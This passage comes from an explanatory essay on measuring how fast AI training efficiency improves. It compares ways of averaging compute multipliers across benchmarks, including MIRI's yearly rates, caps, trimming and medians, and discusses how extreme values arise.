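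The harmonic mean, by contrast, is most influenced by the lowest rate. That rate, 2.1, is one of the least reliable of the twelve because it comes from a line through only two models, released about five weeks apart.

MIRI also tested the effect of single models. The test removes one model from a trend line, lets other models take its place if they now qualify, and fits the line again. These are the results for four levels of the index:

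| Index score | Original rate | Lowest rate after removing one model | Highest rate after removing one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 1.2 | 10 million |
| 30 | 17 | 14 | 26 |
| 40 | 16.5 | 8.5 | 17,000 |
| 45 | 29,985 | 3,300 | 210,000 |

MIRI concludes that outlying models are not the main reason for the fast rates, because even the lowest figures are mostly high. The highest figures are less reassuring, since removing one model can raise the rate at a score of 40 a thousandfold from an ordinary-looking 16.5.

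### The dispute over MIRI's rates

Readers of the analysis argued about whether the wide spread in its rates discredits the method. One critic pointed out that the method can't produce a rate below 1, yet the rates ran from 1.15 to 19,400 with the strictest selection of compute estimates and to above 10¹⁶ with the loosest.

The critic blamed two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which many people believe were trained with a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later developers could easily match such models with less compute. The critic suggested separate figures for catching up with Llama and Grok and for catching up with GPT, Claude and Gemini, since a combined figure isn't accurate for either group.

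Aaron Scher, who wrote the analysis for MIRI, reran it without the two models. The weighted geometric mean fell from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew the claim that the two models drove the results, but thought the drop was large for removing two data points. The critic also preferred the median because outliers affect it less.

Scher agreed that the spread was too wide to be confident in any particular number, but replied that even the lower results were mostly above the older estimate of 3. The two then made similar forecasts for the year to September 2026. Scher expected the compute needed for an index score of 65 to fall 20-fold, and the critic expected it to fall about 13-fold. The spread was therefore a good reason to doubt the estimate's precision, but not to doubt that progress was fast.

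Epoch AI also treats the rate of about 30,000 as a dubious outlier and focuses on the median, but says such results make it trust the approach less. This caution is justified because the same procedure produced both the believable rates and the absurd ones. A median limits the effect of a few bad lines, but can't correct an error that affects all of them. For example, if developers increasingly tune their models for benchmarks, every rate will be too high, and so will the median.

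### Where enormous multipliers come from

#### Tests on which compute hardly helps

Under the straight-line formula used for Minerva, 10^(g/b), the multiplier depends heavily on b, the number of points gained from a tenfold increase in compute. For a technique that adds ten points (g = 10):

| Points from a tenfold increase in compute | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 20 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 100 |
| 2 | 100,000 |
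| 1 | 10 billion |
| 0 | Unlimited |
| −5 | 0.01 |

The technique adds the same ten points in every row. As extra compute becomes less useful, the multiplier grows without limit. If extra compute lowers the score, the technique gets a multiplier below 1 even though it improves the score.

That explains the strange multiplier of 0.05 for chain-of-thought prompting on the Aqua algebra problems, where the fitted line sloped downwards. Davidson and colleagues note that the prompting raised the larger model's score by more than ten percentage points, although a multiplier of 0.05, taken literally, would mean that it did serious harm.

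#### Lines extended beyond the data

A fitted line is more reliable between its data points than beyond them. Davidson and colleagues used one to estimate the gain from training a checker of mathematical solutions on feedback about each step instead of only the final answer. The change added 8 points, while about 200 times as much training compute had added 20. The multiplier is therefore 200^(8/20), or about 8. The 8-point gain is well within the 20-point range of the data.

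By contrast, the multiplier of 400 for the LATS agent program depends on the line continuing far beyond the better of the two models used to fit it.

The larger model in a comparison may also have been trained inefficiently. Google trained the largest PaLM model on too little text for its size, so it did worse than a model with that much compute should have, which makes the techniques compared with it look better. Using PaLM models, Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting at about 9 on several tests and above 67 on a test of joining letters together. Most of their later estimates, from models with a better balance of size and text, were between 1.2 and 2. The later tests also involved less mathematics and symbol manipulation, so the models' training explains only part of the difference.

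Selective reporting makes these problems worse, because the highest published multipliers will tend to come from tests on which the larger models did badly.

#### Training for the test and uncounted compute

InstructGPT's multiplier of 3,900 came from training a model to win human approval and then measuring human approval. Developers can similarly train for a benchmark by choosing data that resemble its questions. This raises the score more than the skill being tested, so the multiplier exaggerates the gain in skill.

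Some large multipliers leave out part of the compute. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of a larger model, BERT, using 3% of BERT's training compute. That is a multiplier of more than 30 for developers who already have BERT, but not for those who must train it first. Distillation also can't improve the most capable model, because it needs a better model to imitate.

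#### Short intervals

Yearly rates can also become extreme when the time between releases is short. If the compute needed for a given level falls by a factor of r in t months, the yearly rate is r^(12/t). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. This gives a yearly rate of 5¹², or about 240 million. If the releases had been six months apart, the rate would have been 25.

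The same thing contributed to MIRI's rate of 29,985. Grok 3 was the first model on that line, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week later with far less compute. The two laboratories had probably been using methods of different quality for some time, but the calculation counted that difference as progress, as if training had become ten times as efficient in a week. Removing Grok 3 still leaves a rate of about 3,300, so this difference is only part of the explanation.

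#### Large gains that are real

Discarding every large multiplier as an outlier would discard some real gains, because some methods help much more at large scales. Gundlach and colleagues point out that at 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better methods might have cut the compute needed only 20-fold. They estimate a gain in the thousands at the largest budgets of 2023.

### Lower bounds, unlimited gains and losses

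#### Lower bounds

Many published multipliers are lower bounds. Raising any multiplier raises all three means, so averaging lower bounds gives a lower bound on the average. The choice of mean affects how informative that bound is.

Three of Toolformer's five multipliers are above 20, one is above 7, and the one for translation is 1. Their arithmetic mean is at least 13.6 and their geometric mean is at least 8.9, with no upper limit on either. The harmonic mean is between 3.9 and 5. It can't exceed 5 because translation alone contributes 1 to the sum of reciprocals. A researcher who wants the harmonic mean should therefore focus on measuring the small multipliers precisely, rather than the large ones.

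The next table shows how each mean handles difficult cases. In each case, two of the three skills have multipliers of 10 and 1, and the first column describes the third.

| Third multiplier | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, for comparison | 37 | 10 | 2.70 | 10 |
| Above 130 | At least 47 | At least 10.9 | 2.71 to 2.73 | 10 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.73 | 10 |
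| 0.01 | 3.7 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 0 | 3.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Missing and left out | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 5.5 |

#### Unlimited multipliers

A multiplier is unlimited if the old method could never match the new one. Davidson and colleagues give the example of agent programs, such as the Minecraft player Voyager, that let a language model do things it can't do alone, like run code, store memories or browse the web. They suggest comparing two agent programs instead, so that the old method can at least attempt the task.

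An unlimited multiplier has a reciprocal of zero, so it adds nothing to the harmonic sum, but its skill still counts towards n. The harmonic mean of an unlimited multiplier and a multiplier of 1 is therefore 2, which is the maximum saving under Amdahl's law.

An unlimited multiplier can overstate the true saving. Suppose the old method's score levels off at 60% however much compute it uses, while the new method reaches 80% with the same budget. The old method never reaches 80%, so the multiplier at that score is unlimited. But someone who only wants to repeat the old work needs a score of 60%. If the new method reaches that with a tenth of the compute, the right multiplier for that person is 10, and the harmonic mean of 10 and 1 is 1.8.

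If the old method could not do a task at all, there was no old work to repeat and the task used none of the old compute, so its weight in the saving should be zero. A new ability to play Minecraft may be very valuable, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed to repeat last year's translations.

#### Skills that get worse

A multiplier below 1 means that the new method does worse than the old one with the same compute. Such a multiplier lowers the harmonic mean more than the other two means. For example, a multiplier of 0.01 adds 100 to the sum of reciprocals, which outweighs any gain elsewhere. This is appropriate if a laboratory must restore the old score, since it would need about 100 times as much compute for that skill. It is too harsh if the laboratory could keep the old method for that skill, because the multiplier would then be 1.

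A multiplier of 0 means the new method can't do the skill at all. The geometric mean then falls to 0 even if 999 other skills improved a thousandfold. Replacing the zero with a tiny positive number, as Fourati does for test scores, avoids this but makes the result depend on the number chosen. With ten skills, making the replacement a million times smaller cuts the geometric mean by a factor of about four.

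#### Missing multipliers

Researchers often leave out a skill they could not measure, which amounts to assuming that its multiplier equals the average of the others. In the last row of the table, that assumed multiplier is 5.5 with the arithmetic mean, 3.2 with the geometric mean and 1.8 with the harmonic mean.

A technique may bring a large gain even if its multiplier is missing. Davidson and colleagues had too little data to calculate a multiplier for Parsel, a program that breaks a coding problem into separate functions and tests combinations of them. Parsel solved 25.5% of the problems on a programming benchmark, while two earlier systems each solved at most 14.5%.

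Trying both a low and a high value for the missing multiplier is safer. If it could be anywhere from 1 to 1,000 and the other two skills have multipliers of 100 and 1, the arithmetic mean is between 34 and 367, the geometric mean between 4.6 and 46, and the harmonic mean between 1.5 and 3.

### Medians, trimming and caps

#### The median

The median is not affected by the size of extreme values and stays finite if fewer than half of the multipliers are unlimited. It also depends less on the choice of weights. MIRI's weights raise the geometric mean of the twelve rates from 30 to 57 but would raise the median only from 16 to 17.

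However, the median can miss large gains. If a method has a multiplier of 1,000 on 49% of skills and 1 on the rest, the median is 1, but if the share improved is 51%, the median is 1,000. Multiplying yearly medians can also give a different result from the median over the whole period. On the farm where a different fruit's harvest rises tenfold each year, the median multiplier is 1 every year, although all three harvests are ten times as large after three years.

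Taking the median of an even number of multipliers still requires choosing a mean, because the median is then the average of the middle two. The middle two of Minerva's four multipliers with majority voting are 12 and 2,400, so the median is 1,206 with the arithmetic mean, 170 with the geometric mean and 24 with the harmonic mean.

#### Trimming

Trimming removes equal numbers of the highest and lowest values before averaging. It can be tested on MIRI's twelve yearly rates and on ten that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calculates in a similar way. Those ten range from 2 to 400, with a median of 10.

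| Rates | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, all twelve | 2,532 | 30 | 10 |
| One removed from each end | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Two removed from each end | 22 | 17 | 15 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, all ten | 79 | 15 | 5.5 |
| One removed from each end | 49 | 13 | 6.1 |
| Two removed from each end | 15 | 10 | 7.4 |

After removing the two highest and two lowest values, the largest mean is no more than twice the smallest. In the second set, removing only one value from each end does not help the arithmetic mean much, because it removes the highest rate, 400, but leaves the next highest, 300. These two rates come from overlapping ranges of capability and are probably based on some of the same models.

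Trimming makes sense here because all the rates in a set are rough estimates of a similar quantity, and the extremes are probably mostly errors. Multipliers for different skills measure different quantities, so an extreme one may be accurate. If a method improves nine skills a hundredfold and does nothing for translation, the multiplier of 1 for translation is accurate, and it is the most important one for anyone who needs translations. Trimming would remove it and give an average of 100.

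#### Caps

A cap replaces every multiplier above some limit with the limit. The best limit is the largest compute ratio that anyone has tested. For Minerva's two hardest tests, that is 67, the ratio between the largest and smallest PaLM models. The table shows the multipliers with majority voting under this cap and under one ten times as high.

| Minerva's multipliers | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
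|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 300,600 | 675 | 16 |
| Capped at 670 | 340 | 75 | 15.8 |
| Capped at 67 | 38 | 24 | 14.3 |

The cap largely determines the arithmetic mean and strongly affects the geometric mean. Davidson and colleagues in effect apply a cap in their summary, which gives the gain on the two mathematics tests as above 2,000 and omits the figure of 1,200,000. A capped average is a lower bound and should be labelled as one.

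Multipliers may also have a natural cap. In the usual model, capability depends on algorithm quality, A, multiplied by training compute, T. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only as long as T is larger than A. With fixed compute, capability can't rise above T², however good the algorithms become. If that is even roughly right, a laboratory with a small compute budget can't use a multiplier of a million measured at the largest scales. But the paper adds that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scales because compute was growing, so the limit might be different if compute stopped growing.

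### Averaging scores before converting to compute

Another remedy is to average the gains in score, then convert the average into a compute multiplier. This is the slope-weighted geometric mean, and it can give a finite answer even when one multiplier is unlimited. Suppose a new method adds 10 points to each of two skills, while giving the old method ten times the compute would have added 20 points to the first and none to the second. The separate multipliers are 3.2 and unlimited. But ten times the compute would have raised the old method's average score by 10 points, as the new method did, so the combined multiplier is 10.

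The conversion still depends on a slope, though now there is only one. For its combined capability score, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the slope and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the yearly multiplier is e^(Δb/k). The paper estimates k from three families of Llama models, each trained with the same methods at different sizes:

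| Family | k | Yearly multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 | 7 to 50 |

With the average slope of 0.168, the multiplier is about 6. The paper describes the low slope for LLaMA 3.1 as suspicious but gives no strong reason to exclude it. Estimating the slope from all the models at once gives a lower multiplier, 2.7, because later models had both more compute and better methods, so the slope includes some of the benefit of the methods. A regression that estimates the slope and the yearly progress together gives a multiplier of 20.

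Averaging the scores first therefore prevents one odd benchmark from producing a multiplier of a million, but an error in the slope affects the whole result. Averaging first also hides which skills improved. A reader who sees only the combined score can't calculate the harmonic mean of the separate multipliers or tell that one of them was 1.

### Publishing the whole distribution

Researchers can also report all the multipliers and let readers choose how to combine them. Forecasts can use a whole distribution, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) does to study whether AI research could keep accelerating with no growth in computing power or staff. One condition for this in the paper's model is that efficiency grows faster than the amount of research work.

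Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli pools four of them, one for the compute needed to run models and three for training. The resulting distribution has a central value of 2.5-fold a year and a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. In logarithms, the central rate is 0.92 a year, and the growth rate of research staff is 0.86. Their ratio is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1, so a forecaster using only the central values would conclude that the condition holds.

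Tadepalli instead drew 200,000 random combinations of the model's inputs. The condition held in 56% of them. A second condition, on how quickly AI becomes able to do more kinds of research task, must also hold, and both held in 49%. The two conditions never held together in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but did in 85% of the fastest fifth. The central ratio of 1.07 does not show this variation. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of such an acceleration, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

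A useful table of multipliers across skills would give the score and compute budget at which the researchers made each comparison. It would also label each figure as a measurement, a lower bound or an extrapolation, and show how many points a tenfold increase in compute would have added. The table should include skills that showed no gain or got worse.

A range can describe either uncertainty or real differences between skills. Epoch AI's best guess for yearly progress is about 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. That range describes uncertainty about one overall rate, so more data could narrow it. A method with a multiplier of 2 on its least improved skill and 50 on its most improved has the same range, and would keep it even if every measurement were exact.
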